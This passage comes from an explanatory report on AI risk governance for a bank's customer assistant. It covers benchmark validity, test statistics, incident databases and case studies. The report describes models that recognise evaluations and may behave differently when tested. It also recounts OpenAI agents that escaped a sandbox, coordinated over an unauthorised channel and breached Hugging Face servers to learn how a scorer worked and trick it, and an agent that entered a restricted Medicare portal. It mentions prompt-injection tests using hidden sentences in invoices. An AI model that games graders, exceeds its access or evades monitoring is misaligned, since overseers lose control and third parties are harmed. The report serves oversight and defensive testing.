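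Gray Swan sells security testing and benefits when buyers worry about such differences. It also keeps the test items private, which makes the results hard to check. An average over scenarios can also hide a pattern that matters to a buyer. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The bank could keep the first model away from the kind of task where it cheats, but if it used the second, it would have to monitor it on every kind of task.

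Counts of cheating also depend on the definition and on what the testers detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI uses a language model to search the records for such cases, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the search may miss some. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false alarms, but it warns that its tool may have missed others.

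Under the EU AI Act, an assistant could have the same risk level whichever of these models it used. A team that wrote "confabulation: medium" in its risk register would have no reason to change the entry if the supplier swapped one model for another.

### Model scores and the bank's system

Entries in such rankings specify how a model is configured as well as which model it is. Artificial Analysis's September list, for example, includes Claude Fable 5.1 at two effort settings and specifies its "fallback", an arrangement for passing requests to another model. If a bank buys the same model with a lower effort setting to save money, Artificial Analysis may not have tested that configuration.

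Test results also depend on how the model is accessed. The bank would probably connect its assistant through a developer interface, which lets its own software send requests to the model. An employee who tries the supplier's public chatbot could be testing filters, search tools and instructions that the bank's customers will never have. The team should ask the supplier which safeguards apply to the type of access it is buying, and then test the model through that type of access.

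A system can also perform better than the model it uses. The bank's assistant receives the current tariff with each question about fees, so it can copy a figure that a model without documents would have to guess. It could therefore do much better on fees than its model does on general knowledge, or worse if the tariff store is out of date. A published score can help the bank choose two or three models to try, but it can't replace a test of the assistant.

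### What a clean result allows

Suppose the bank asks the finished assistant 300 questions and finds no errors. By the 3 / n rule that applied to its test of fee replies, the team can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, which allows up to 2,000 wrong replies out of 200,000 a month. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show whether it is. Telling the executive who approves the launch that the team can rule out more than about 2,000 wrong replies a month is therefore more useful than saying it found no errors, though that is also accurate.

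Even this statement requires independent trials. Employees often write a few dozen questions and then vary the wording, and an assistant that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others too. With m versions of each question and a correlation of ρ between their results, n trials are worth only about this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 300 questions consist of 30 originals in ten versions each, and ρ is 0.5, the test gives about as much information as 55 independent questions. Finding no errors then rules out only error rates above roughly 5%, or more than 10,000 wrong replies a month. Asking one question many times shows how much a model's replies vary, since chance affects its choice of words. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal. But asking one question about overdrafts five times doesn't replace asking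 about four other products.

The questions also have to be new to the people who built the assistant. If the technical staff revise its instructions until it passes all 300, the formula no longer applies, because they kept revising until they got that result. The same thing may have happened with ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test. Over four years of competitions, developers ran about 10,000 evaluations against its hidden questions, and its creators now suspect that the entries fit those questions too closely. The bank can avoid this by keeping a second set of questions that the technical staff never see and using it only once, before deciding whether to launch.

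When a failure is rare, a test's result can depend more on how the answers are marked than on the assistant. Suppose the bank has a language model mark 5,000 replies, of which 25 are wrong. If the marker catches 80% of wrong replies and rejects 1% of correct ones, it will flag 20 real errors and about 50 correct replies. The apparent error rate is then 1.4%, almost three times the true rate of 0.5%. People can remove the false alarms by checking the 70 flagged replies in an afternoon, but to find the five missed errors they would have to read a large sample of the rest.

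Sample size limits what testing can show about rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one reply in a million sends a customer's money to a fraudster, the bank would need about three million independent trials without a failure, and an attacker would look for the cases those trials left out. Stopping the assistant from editing lists of payees would be much cheaper. Testing suits errors frequent enough to count, but for rarer ones, limiting what the system can do is usually the better control.

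### How benchmarks mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and buyers use to compare models. Its usefulness to the bank depends above all on construct validity, which is how well the test measures what it is meant to measure. The name of a test can be misleading. For example, a buyer might mistake the hallucination rate for the share of replies that are false.

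*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk assessment to benchmarks themselves. It reviews the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark could give users faulty information for a real decision, along with 196 measures to mitigate them. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, adapts a NIST procedure for information security. Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, on the pessimistic assumption that it will happen. Measures taken by the benchmark's creators then reduce the severity, the likelihood or both.

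One failure mode is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1, so the initial risk is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Restricting access lowers the likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and earns the benchmark 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. Reductions multiply, so two measures that each halve a likelihood leave a quarter of it. McGregor and colleagues add up the points in five dimensions and convert them to a scale from 0 (none of the known risk removed) to 100 (all of it removed). The table gives the scores of four benchmarks that a governance team might come across.

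| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (product safety) | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 |
| DecodingTrust (privacy part) | 0 | 38 | 42 | 21 | 39 |

Longevity, the ability of a benchmark to stay informative over time, was the weakest dimension by far, with 24 of the 26 benchmarks scoring 28 or less. Academic researchers wrote most of the benchmarks and published the questions so that others could repeat the experiments. Developers can then train on those questions, deliberately or by accident, so a high score on an old public test may show only that a model has seen them. McGregor and colleagues don't fault the academics, because publishing the questions helps research even if it harms buyers.

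No benchmark scored above 59 for comprehensiveness. Sixteen of the 26 had a task definition too broad for any reasonable set of questions to cover, and their creators did nothing about it. The bank should watch for this whenever a supplier advertises a "safety" or "trust" score. One threat to correctness is using language models to write the test questions, which may favour or penalise particular models. Artificial Analysis also used a language model to generate the questions for its guessing test. McGregor and colleagues suggest comparing the models that may have benefited with other models, and dropping the generated questions if the advantage proves real.

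BenchRisk shares some weaknesses with risk matrices. Its severities and reductions are expert estimates, but it multiplies and adds them as though they were measurements. When five of the researchers separately scored BBQ, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures, and kappa was 0.53. That is much better than the agreement on likelihood and severity in the Farsight study, but scores could still differ considerably depending on who assigns them.

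AILuminate's first place also deserves some suspicion. Some of the researchers had helped to create it, and the team started its list of failure modes with problems found in AILuminate's predecessor. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this order could favour the benchmarks they examined first. They also expect outside scoring to understate what benchmarks do, because creators may not document every measure they take. In future, the researchers will accept creators' statements without evidence.

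More importantly, nobody has shown that people make better decisions with a high-scoring benchmark. McGregor and colleagues checked how quickly models reached human performance on seven benchmarks and found slower progress on the one with high longevity, but they consider the sample far too small to support a conclusion. The list of 57 failure modes is more useful to the bank than the scores. A team can use it to ask, for example, whether a supplier's result comes with a margin of error, who wrote the questions and whether the supplier had seen them.

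Some testers have already made their benchmarks more private. In the October edition of its index, Artificial Analysis bases 60% of the result on private questions or answers, and it removed the public questions from its guessing test. This makes the test harder to train for but also harder to inspect, so the bank can't see whether any of the questions concern consumer finance. The bank could test its own assistant on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis published in 2025, but it couldn't compare the result directly with the new rankings.

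### Models that recognise a test

Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the company's own safety tests, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations. This makes it harder to rule out that the model behaves differently when tested, though recognition alone doesn't prove that it does.

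An invented example shows the effect on the evidence. A model recognises 60% of test cases and never misbehaves in them, and it misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes for real. The test will then show:

0.60 × 0 + 0.40 × 1% = 0.4%

The rate is 1% in use, when the model is not being tested. Running 100,000 test cases instead of 1,000 would not correct the error, and would only make the testers more certain of 0.4%. If the model recognised every case as a test, they would find no misbehaviour, and the calculation for clean results would give them a reassuringly low upper limit that was worthless.

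A model's ability to notice that it is being tested matters more for some failures than others. A model that has never seen the bank's fees can't produce the correct figure by noticing a test, though it might abstain more often. Cheating is more of a concern, since a model could avoid it in a test and still do it elsewhere. So the bank can have more confidence in a measured error rate for fees than in a supplier's report that its agent never took a forbidden shortcut.

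The bank also has an advantage over the supplier because it can test the model with real questions from its call centre records, which should contain fewer signs of a test. Replies sampled from live use are better still because no test is taking place, and this is a strong reason to treat the results of the test before launch as provisional.

### The case for measurement and the case against it

Some of the preceding evidence supports basing AI governance mainly on tests. Experts who rated the likelihood of harms in the Farsight study agreed barely more than they would have by chance, while two teams that run the same test on the same system should get similar numbers. The measured differences between models are also too large to ignore. The highest guessing rate is about 15 times the lowest, and the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. A questionnaire about intended use would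 not reveal these differences. A test can also show that a team was wrong, whereas a rating of "medium" is rarely proved wrong.

A test covers only the failures that somebody thought to include. A bank that had never heard of hidden instructions would leave them out of its test and get an excellent result. Questionnaires and hazard analyses have the same limitation, but a test score given as a percentage can look more complete than a list of concerns.

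Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol within a week, and the guessing rate fell from 60% to 54%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). A bank that began a two-week test of GPT-6 Sol on its release would still have been running the test when the successor appeared. Newer models do not always guess less often. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in the guessing rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, but GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

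An update can improve a model overall but make it worse at the task a buyer cares about. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points in the Intelligence Index but lost 14 on a test of questions about software code, because it left out key facts more often. An assistant would have a similar problem if it stopped mentioning that customers under 26 don't pay the account fee.

Test results go out of date, which is a good reason not to rely on last year's test but hardly a reason to stop testing. A process requirement stays valid for longer, mainly because it contains no claim about any particular model. If the bank's procedure requires a new test of the assistant after each update, and someone has the authority to stop the assistant if it fails, the procedure keeps the results current and the test supplies the evidence about the model that the procedure lacks.

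The most serious limitation of published tests is that they leave out the context of use, which here includes the bank's tariff store, customers and reviewers. Artificial Analysis cautions that its index "may not apply directly to every use case". Even a perfect measurement of the error rate wouldn't show how many customers notice an error or how many lose money. The bank should therefore use measurements to choose a model, check whether an update made things worse and test whether the model follows hidden instructions, but measurements can't settle whether 60 wrong replies a month are acceptable.

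### What the bank can test for itself

The bank can test for all five failure modes in its assessment by sending inputs to its own assistant and examining the outputs, even though it can't inspect the model's weights or training data.

| Failure mode | Test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Ask about fees that don't exist or are missing from the tariff store | Replies that state a figure anyway |
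| Decline on changed data | Change a fee in a test copy of the tariff store and ask again | Replies that still give the old figure |
| Prompt injection | Upload invoices with many different hidden sentences | Invoices that get the assistant to confirm the false account number |
| Specification gaming | Call back customers whose conversations ended without a transfer | Customers whose problem remains unsolved |
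| Over-reliance | Add known errors to the practice replies that employees review | Errors that employees approve |

The first three tests need only a copy of the assistant and a few days' work. In the injection test, the team should focus more on whether any sentence works than on the average success rate, because a fraudster will reuse the one that does. The fourth has to wait for a trial with customers. The bank should run the fifth at the normal workload and pace, since employees who read ten replies an hour will catch more errors than those who read a hundred. If the assistant answers in two languages, the team should run the language-dependent tests in both.

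McGregor and colleagues' findings on longevity suggest that the bank should not publish its test questions or give the supplier the full set, and should regularly replace some of them. Since the questions pass through the supplier's computers whenever the bank runs the test, the contract should also prohibit the supplier from training on them.

After launch, the bank needs a quick way to notice that the supplier has changed something. It could draw 300 questions a day from a large store and compare the answers with the tariff. At an error rate of 0.5%, it would expect one or two wrong answers a day, and six or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 220. If a faulty update raised the rate to 5%, the bank would expect 15 wrong answers a day, and an alarm set at six would almost certainly go off on the first day. A rise from 0.5% to 1% would be much harder to detect. To have an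 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 4,700 replies from each version, or about 16 days of checks before the change and 16 after.

The bank should also ask the supplier to keep the model version fixed for an agreed period and to announce changes in advance. Then the team can run its tests on the new version while customers still use the old one. If the supplier refuses, the bank may first learn from the daily check that its approved assistant now runs on a different model.

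## Incident records and cases from deployed systems

The bank's daily check can detect only the kinds of failure that its team thought to test for. The team could learn of other kinds from failures at other organisations, which could also show whether following a framework would have helped. The best-known public collection of such failures is the AI Incident Database, whose editors gather press reports and accept submissions from anyone.

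### What 480 incidents reveal about monitoring

For *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) searched this database for signs of the procedures that organisations should have in place after launch under the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. From 1,365 records, they kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned governance after deployment. They then removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. The study therefore provides little evidence about failures that involve an attacker, such as the forged invoice.

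The researchers searched the press reports for keywords using automated text analysis and combined the results with the database's own labels, rather than reading each case as a lawyer would. They rated each incident against nine provisions as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence. The table shows four of the provisions.

| What the researchers looked for | How they coded it | Result |
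|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after launch (EU AI Act, Article 72) | How the incident came to light, plus words about monitoring | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Reports of serious incidents to authorities (EU AI Act, Article 73) | A severity label, plus evidence of a report | No evidence in 82.9% of applicable incidents |
| Continuous monitoring (NIST framework) | Signs of monitoring in the press reports | Evidence in 9.4% |
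| Withdrawal of the system (NIST framework) | Words such as "recall", "suspension" and "shutdown" | Evidence in 57.5% |

Only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) became known through the organisation's own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts revealed the other 456. More than half the organisations withdrew or suspended the system, but usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

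A press article is a poor place to look for a control, however. If a newspaper reported that the bank's assistant had misquoted an overdraft fee, the article would probably include the customer's story, the amount and the bank's apology. It would hardly mention that the bank asks the assistant 300 test questions a day, so a keyword search would find no monitoring. The share of incidents with visible evidence is roughly:

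visible evidence = share with monitoring × share of those whose monitoring the press mentions

Going by the published percentages, about 45 incidents, or 9.4%, had at least partial evidence under Article 72. This is consistent with 9.4% of the organisations having monitoring, if the press always mentions it, or 94%, if the press mentions it one time in ten. Keyword searches can also overcount working monitoring, because an article about monitoring that failed contains the same word as one about monitoring that worked. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that they are not making legal findings, and leave comparing their coding with experts' judgements to future research.

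The word "non-compliant" is also misleading because of the dates. The EU's duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III start in December 2027, so none of these organisations could have broken them yet. The 77.1% refers to all 480 incidents, although Article 72 covers only high-risk systems. NIST's framework is voluntary and dates from January 2023, after many of the incidents. Of the three texts, only the GDPR applied throughout the period. The study also mislabels some of NIST's categories. For example, it treats Manage 3 as communication and transparency, but that category concerns third-party risks.

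In the study's most striking comparison, 87.5% of the incidents that organisations detected themselves counted as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that organisations with good monitoring may simply be better run. A more basic problem is that their coding for Article 72 already includes how the incident came to light, so the comparison partly measures the same thing twice, and the very small p-value doesn't correct for that.

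The 5% figure also depends on which failures become public. As an invented example, suppose organisations catch half of 10,000 failures themselves and outsiders catch the rest, but only 1% of the first group reach the press, compared with 19% of the second. The public record would then contain 50 failures caught by organisations and 950 caught by outsiders, so organisations would seem to detect only 5% of their failures when they actually detect half. Company records can look quite different. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services (Yan and colleagues, 2025), which found that people reported 38.3% of them and automated monitors caught the rest. However, those monitors may be better at noticing a service that stops responding than a wrong fee.

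The 456 cases still show that when a failure becomes public, an outsider has nearly always found it, so the bank should connect its complaints desk to the people who can change the assistant.

### Definitions, reports and causes

To count incidents, people have to agree on what an incident is. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions and find that some include events that could have caused harm, while others include only events that did. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

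If an employee at the bank notices a false account number just before a customer pays a forged invoice, the event would qualify for the AI Incident Database but probably not under the OECD's or the EU's definition. If a customer loses 30 euros because of a misquoted fee, the loss could count under the OECD's definition if the bank broke an obligation that protects consumers' rights, but it would be unlikely to count as a serious incident in the EU. Researchers also disagree about when repeated failures count as one incident. If an outdated tariff leads to 2,000 wrong replies, the bank could record one incident or 2,000. A rise in recorded incidents can therefore reflect changes in definitions or reporting as well as changes in how systems behave.

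The databases are even weaker on causes. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, including one for technical causes that lets editors mark each cause as known or potential. But according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database, so the bank's team can't look up how many wrong answers came from outdated documents and how many from confabulation. Even complete labels would depend on the quality of the underlying reports, and journalists rarely have the logs needed to tell these causes apart. Other researchers have used language models to suggest causes from incident reports, which can give an investigator ideas but can't replace the missing logs.

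Reports to authorities could eventually supply more detail. The European Commission's draft template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. The OECD's reporting framework has categories such as over-reliance, intentional misuse and human error, with space for failures in the data, the model or the system. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions may get uninformative answers if they come without enough guidance. For example, a bank could truthfully write that "the assistant gave incorrect information" without explaining why.

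The bank can keep a better record of its own failures. For each wrong reply, the technical staff could save the model version, the documents the assistant retrieved, the reply and the name of whoever noticed the error. The team needs this record to tell later whether a wrong fee came from an outdated tariff or was made up. The staff should also record near misses, which established high-risk industries collect systematically but AI has no widely used system for collecting. Because customers' messages contain personal data, the bank has to decide how long to keep them.

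Because the databases do not establish what caused most incidents, well-documented individual cases are more useful for judging a framework. The three cases below involve a government, a supplier of hospital software and an AI developer. They are not a representative sample, and hindsight makes it easier to say what an assessment should have contained.

### Canada's visa triage system

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a statistical system to sort applications for temporary visas by complexity. The system can find a simple application eligible, and an officer then checks the applicant's security and criminal record. Officers assess all other applications in full. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says the system began in 2018 with applications from China and India, and that it never refuses an application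 or recommends refusal. Officers can assess the eligibility of simple files 87% faster with it. To check the system, IRCC sends some of the files it would approve to officers for full review.

IRCC published its impact assessment in January 2022. The system received Level 2 of four (IRCC, *Q-1772*, 2023). Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, found that the assessment rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system only sorts applications and automates only positive decisions. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk asked for a longer explanation.

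Canada's National Research Council reviewed the system in 2018. Its reviewers praised the choice of a decision tree, a type of model whose rules people can read, and endorsed retraining it every three months. They looked mainly at the modelling and much less at how officers decide. The review predates the 2019 directive that made impact assessments mandatory, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the directive.

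It is harder to establish what happened afterwards, because the complaints are about refusals and delays rather than a proven error in the sorting. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and studied the roughly 5% specifically about temporary visas. Applicants compared waiting times and tried to work out how much money counted as enough. One wrote that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant, wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared a second refusal. The researchers treat the posts as personal accounts and do not claim they represent all applicants.

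Some lawyers suspect that automation plays a part in the refusals. One told The Canadian Press, in a report that CJME carried, that almost every refusal contained the same stock phrases and no sign that an officer had considered the evidence. Another, in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application, and argued that they look for reasons to refuse files flagged as high-risk. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* says that none of the department's AI tools can make or recommend refusals. According to the impact assessment, officers do not see the system's analysis either. If so, they cannot defer to it directly, though they might still infer something from the group of files they receive.

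If officers do rely too much on the sorting, the problem would fall under NIST's heading for human-AI configuration. The lists of specific failures have no obvious heading for long waits. Both judgements are inferences. An impact assessment would be the natural place to consider waiting, but Das and colleagues argue that such assessments neglect time as a source of harm. They also point out that the system mostly speeds up applications that were already straightforward. This doesn't prove that it slows down the others, since officers who spend less time on simple files may have more for difficult ones. If the department had predicted waiting times for simple and difficult applications before launch, it could have compared the predictions with the results.

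Canada also publishes a register of 409 government AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) finds that the register describes what the tools can do but obscures the human judgement, staff training and handling of uncertainty needed to run them. For example, a reader would have trouble learning how much officers depend on a listed triage tool.

### Epic's sepsis model

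The second case is older and does not involve a language model, but the error is easier to measure. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, offered a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic's own tests gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

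Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis (67%). It would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only about 12% involved sepsis. In only 183 stays, it identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

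Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. In 2022 it revised the model, as Ross (2022) reported for the health news site STAT in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

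The change concerning antibiotics addressed an important weakness. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order can predict sepsis without giving the doctor any new information. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) later found that, on predictions made before doctors had recognised the illness, the original model's AUC was close to 0.5, about what guessing would achieve.

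NIST published its framework after everything described here except the 2024 study, so hospitals could not have used it when they first installed the model. Had it existed then, Measure 2.5 would have covered both weaknesses. A diligent team would presumably have checked external validity by testing the model on its own patients, and construct validity by asking whether the model detected sepsis or doctors' suspicions of it. A less diligent team could have filed Epic's AUC as proof of validity, much as the bank could file its supplier's benchmark score.

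The Michigan researchers could test the model with an existing method because hospitals already had the patient records and the later diagnoses. However, they tested it at only one academic medical centre, and it may have performed better or worse elsewhere, which is also why each hospital needed its own test.

### OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal tests of how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) explains that it left out the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such work because it wanted to measure their maximum ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had tested that environment beforehand.

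The agents got out anyway and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to do this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) summarises their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents communicated over a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks properly. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer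 worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

This is specification gaming on a large scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among these 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training.

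OpenAI missed several warnings. An internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how significant the agents' communication was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI received the alert that led it to its own agents.

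OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it had learned from the incident. The outside investigators examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

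In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was working on health research (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). On 18 June it entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been affected (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI notified Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes further delays within the government.

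Public accounts of the Medicare case focus on the breach and the late notice, not on any prior assessment of the task. A framework that sorts systems by intended use would probably have rated health research using public statistics as harmless. Services Australia could not have found the agent by assessing its own AI systems, because the agent belonged to someone else. Both points are inferences, but they matter to the bank because other people's agents can also reach its website and customer portal. The team should ask the security staff to include such agents in their plans, even though they will never appear in the bank's inventory of AI systems.

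The existing lists cover only parts of what happened. OWASP's entry on excessive agency doesn't quite fit, because these agents obtained access that nobody had given them. MIT's repository comes closer, with one subdomain for AI that pursues goals that conflict with human ones and another for risks from interactions between AI systems. It is also an inference that a team using both could have listed agents that cheat and agents that cooperate, but probably not the route these agents took.

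Legal reporting duties may not have covered the Hugging Face case. The Next Web points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a general-purpose model is on the market, and the model that did most of the work was never on the market. California's law, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, includes some events without physical harm, but only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether a hacking test that went wrong meets those conditions.

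METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents in future. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the behaviour came from particular training runs, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, which suggests that an entry based on press articles can contain little of this information.

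### Neglected procedures or unforeseen failures

One reading of these cases is that organisations knew what to do but did not do it. Hospitals relied on a supplier's figures without testing the model on their own patients. OpenAI had a monitoring system that it did not use on a dangerous test, and staff who saw early signs did not pass them on effectively. Canada's immigration department published a peer review that was older than the rules it was meant to satisfy. If so, following the existing frameworks would help more than adding a new one.

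The other explanation is that the procedures did not anticipate the failure. OpenAI's isolated environment had passed its tests, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. Hundreds of agents working on separate tasks then cooperated without permission. In Canada, the department filled in the questionnaire as required, but its answers barely covered how a year of waiting affects a family.

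The first reading is hard to disprove because the frameworks are general. When an organisation monitors one thing and misses another, anyone can say afterwards that it should have monitored more. A fairer test is whether the procedure would have led a competent team to take a specific action before the failure. The 480 coded incidents can't settle this, because press reports contain too little detail about procedures.

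The sepsis model fits the first reading best, because the test was obvious, the data were available, and the Michigan team needed no special insight into AI to run it. The visa case does not clearly support either reading, because nobody has shown that the sorting itself failed. If long waits turn out to be part of the harm, the second reading would explain why a completed assessment gave them so little weight.

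The OpenAI case supports both readings, at different stages. A risk assessment could hardly have identified the particular flaws that let the agents out. But the staff who noticed unauthorised internet access in May did not need to know why the agents had sought it in order to stop the test. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind, which requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

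The bank can adopt the same rule without predicting every failure. It could list the few files and functions that the assistant needs, and have the software switch the assistant off if it tries to use anything else. An employee would then investigate before switching it back on. This would not stop the assistant from quoting a wrong overdraft fee, because it is supposed to read the tariff store and answer questions about it. The bank still needs someone to notice that the tariff is out of date.

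## Surveys of organisations and outside reviews of their assessments

The documented failures at OpenAI, Epic's customers and Canada's immigration department involve only a few organisations. To learn how governance teams usually work, researchers mostly survey them, and the results depend on the question. Suppose that among 1,000 companies, 800 have a compliance officer who has heard of NIST's framework, 400 say they follow it, and 100 can produce a test they ran because of it. Surveys of these companies could put "adoption" at 80%, 40% or 10%.

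### What the surveys measure

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* comes from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories took part, and 77% said that their organisation was working on AI governance. Among organisations that already used AI, the figure was close to 90%. In the 2025 AI Pulse Poll by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, 28% of more than 3,000 professionals said that their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy.

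The two results are compatible, since a committee that has met once is working on AI governance but may not have written anything. Neither percentage shows how many organisations use a named framework, who carries out their assessments or whether anyone tests the models. A researcher could count certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 but would have to rely on survey answers for NIST's framework, where even an honest "yes" may refer to only a few subcategories.

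The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose that 30% of companies test their AI systems before launch, and that 20% of these companies answer a survey, compared with 5% of the others. The share of respondents who test would be:

0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 63%

The survey's figure would be more than twice the true share, and a larger sample would not correct the error. Members of a governance association probably work for organisations that take governance more seriously than most, and a sponsor that sells governance software benefits if buyers think their competitors are ahead.

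A more useful survey would have questions about one recent decision, such as when the organisation last approved an AI system, whether anyone tested that system in the form customers use, and whether the test results changed the decision. Respondents could still exaggerate, but they would have to make up an event rather than just tick "partly implemented".

### Whether adoption reduces harm

No published study appears to show that organisations have fewer or smaller failures after they adopt one of these frameworks. The simulated lender had no comparison group, so it can't show this either.

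Some research puts numbers on the benefit of better governance without measuring it. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, model the risk from employees who use personal accounts with tools such as ChatGPT at work. They define five levels of maturity, from a simple ban to continuous monitoring, and seven families of technical controls, such as software that blocks confidential text from leaving the company. The more of these families a company has in place, the smaller the part of the risk that its framework fails to cover in practice:

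remaining gap = initial gap × (1 − 0.90 × share of controls in place)

They also assume that only a quarter of a framework's coverage is enforceable when employees own the accounts, so a framework that covered every relevant risk on paper would start with a gap of 75%. The gap falls to 46% at the third level, with three of the seven families in place, and to 7.5% at the fifth, with all seven.

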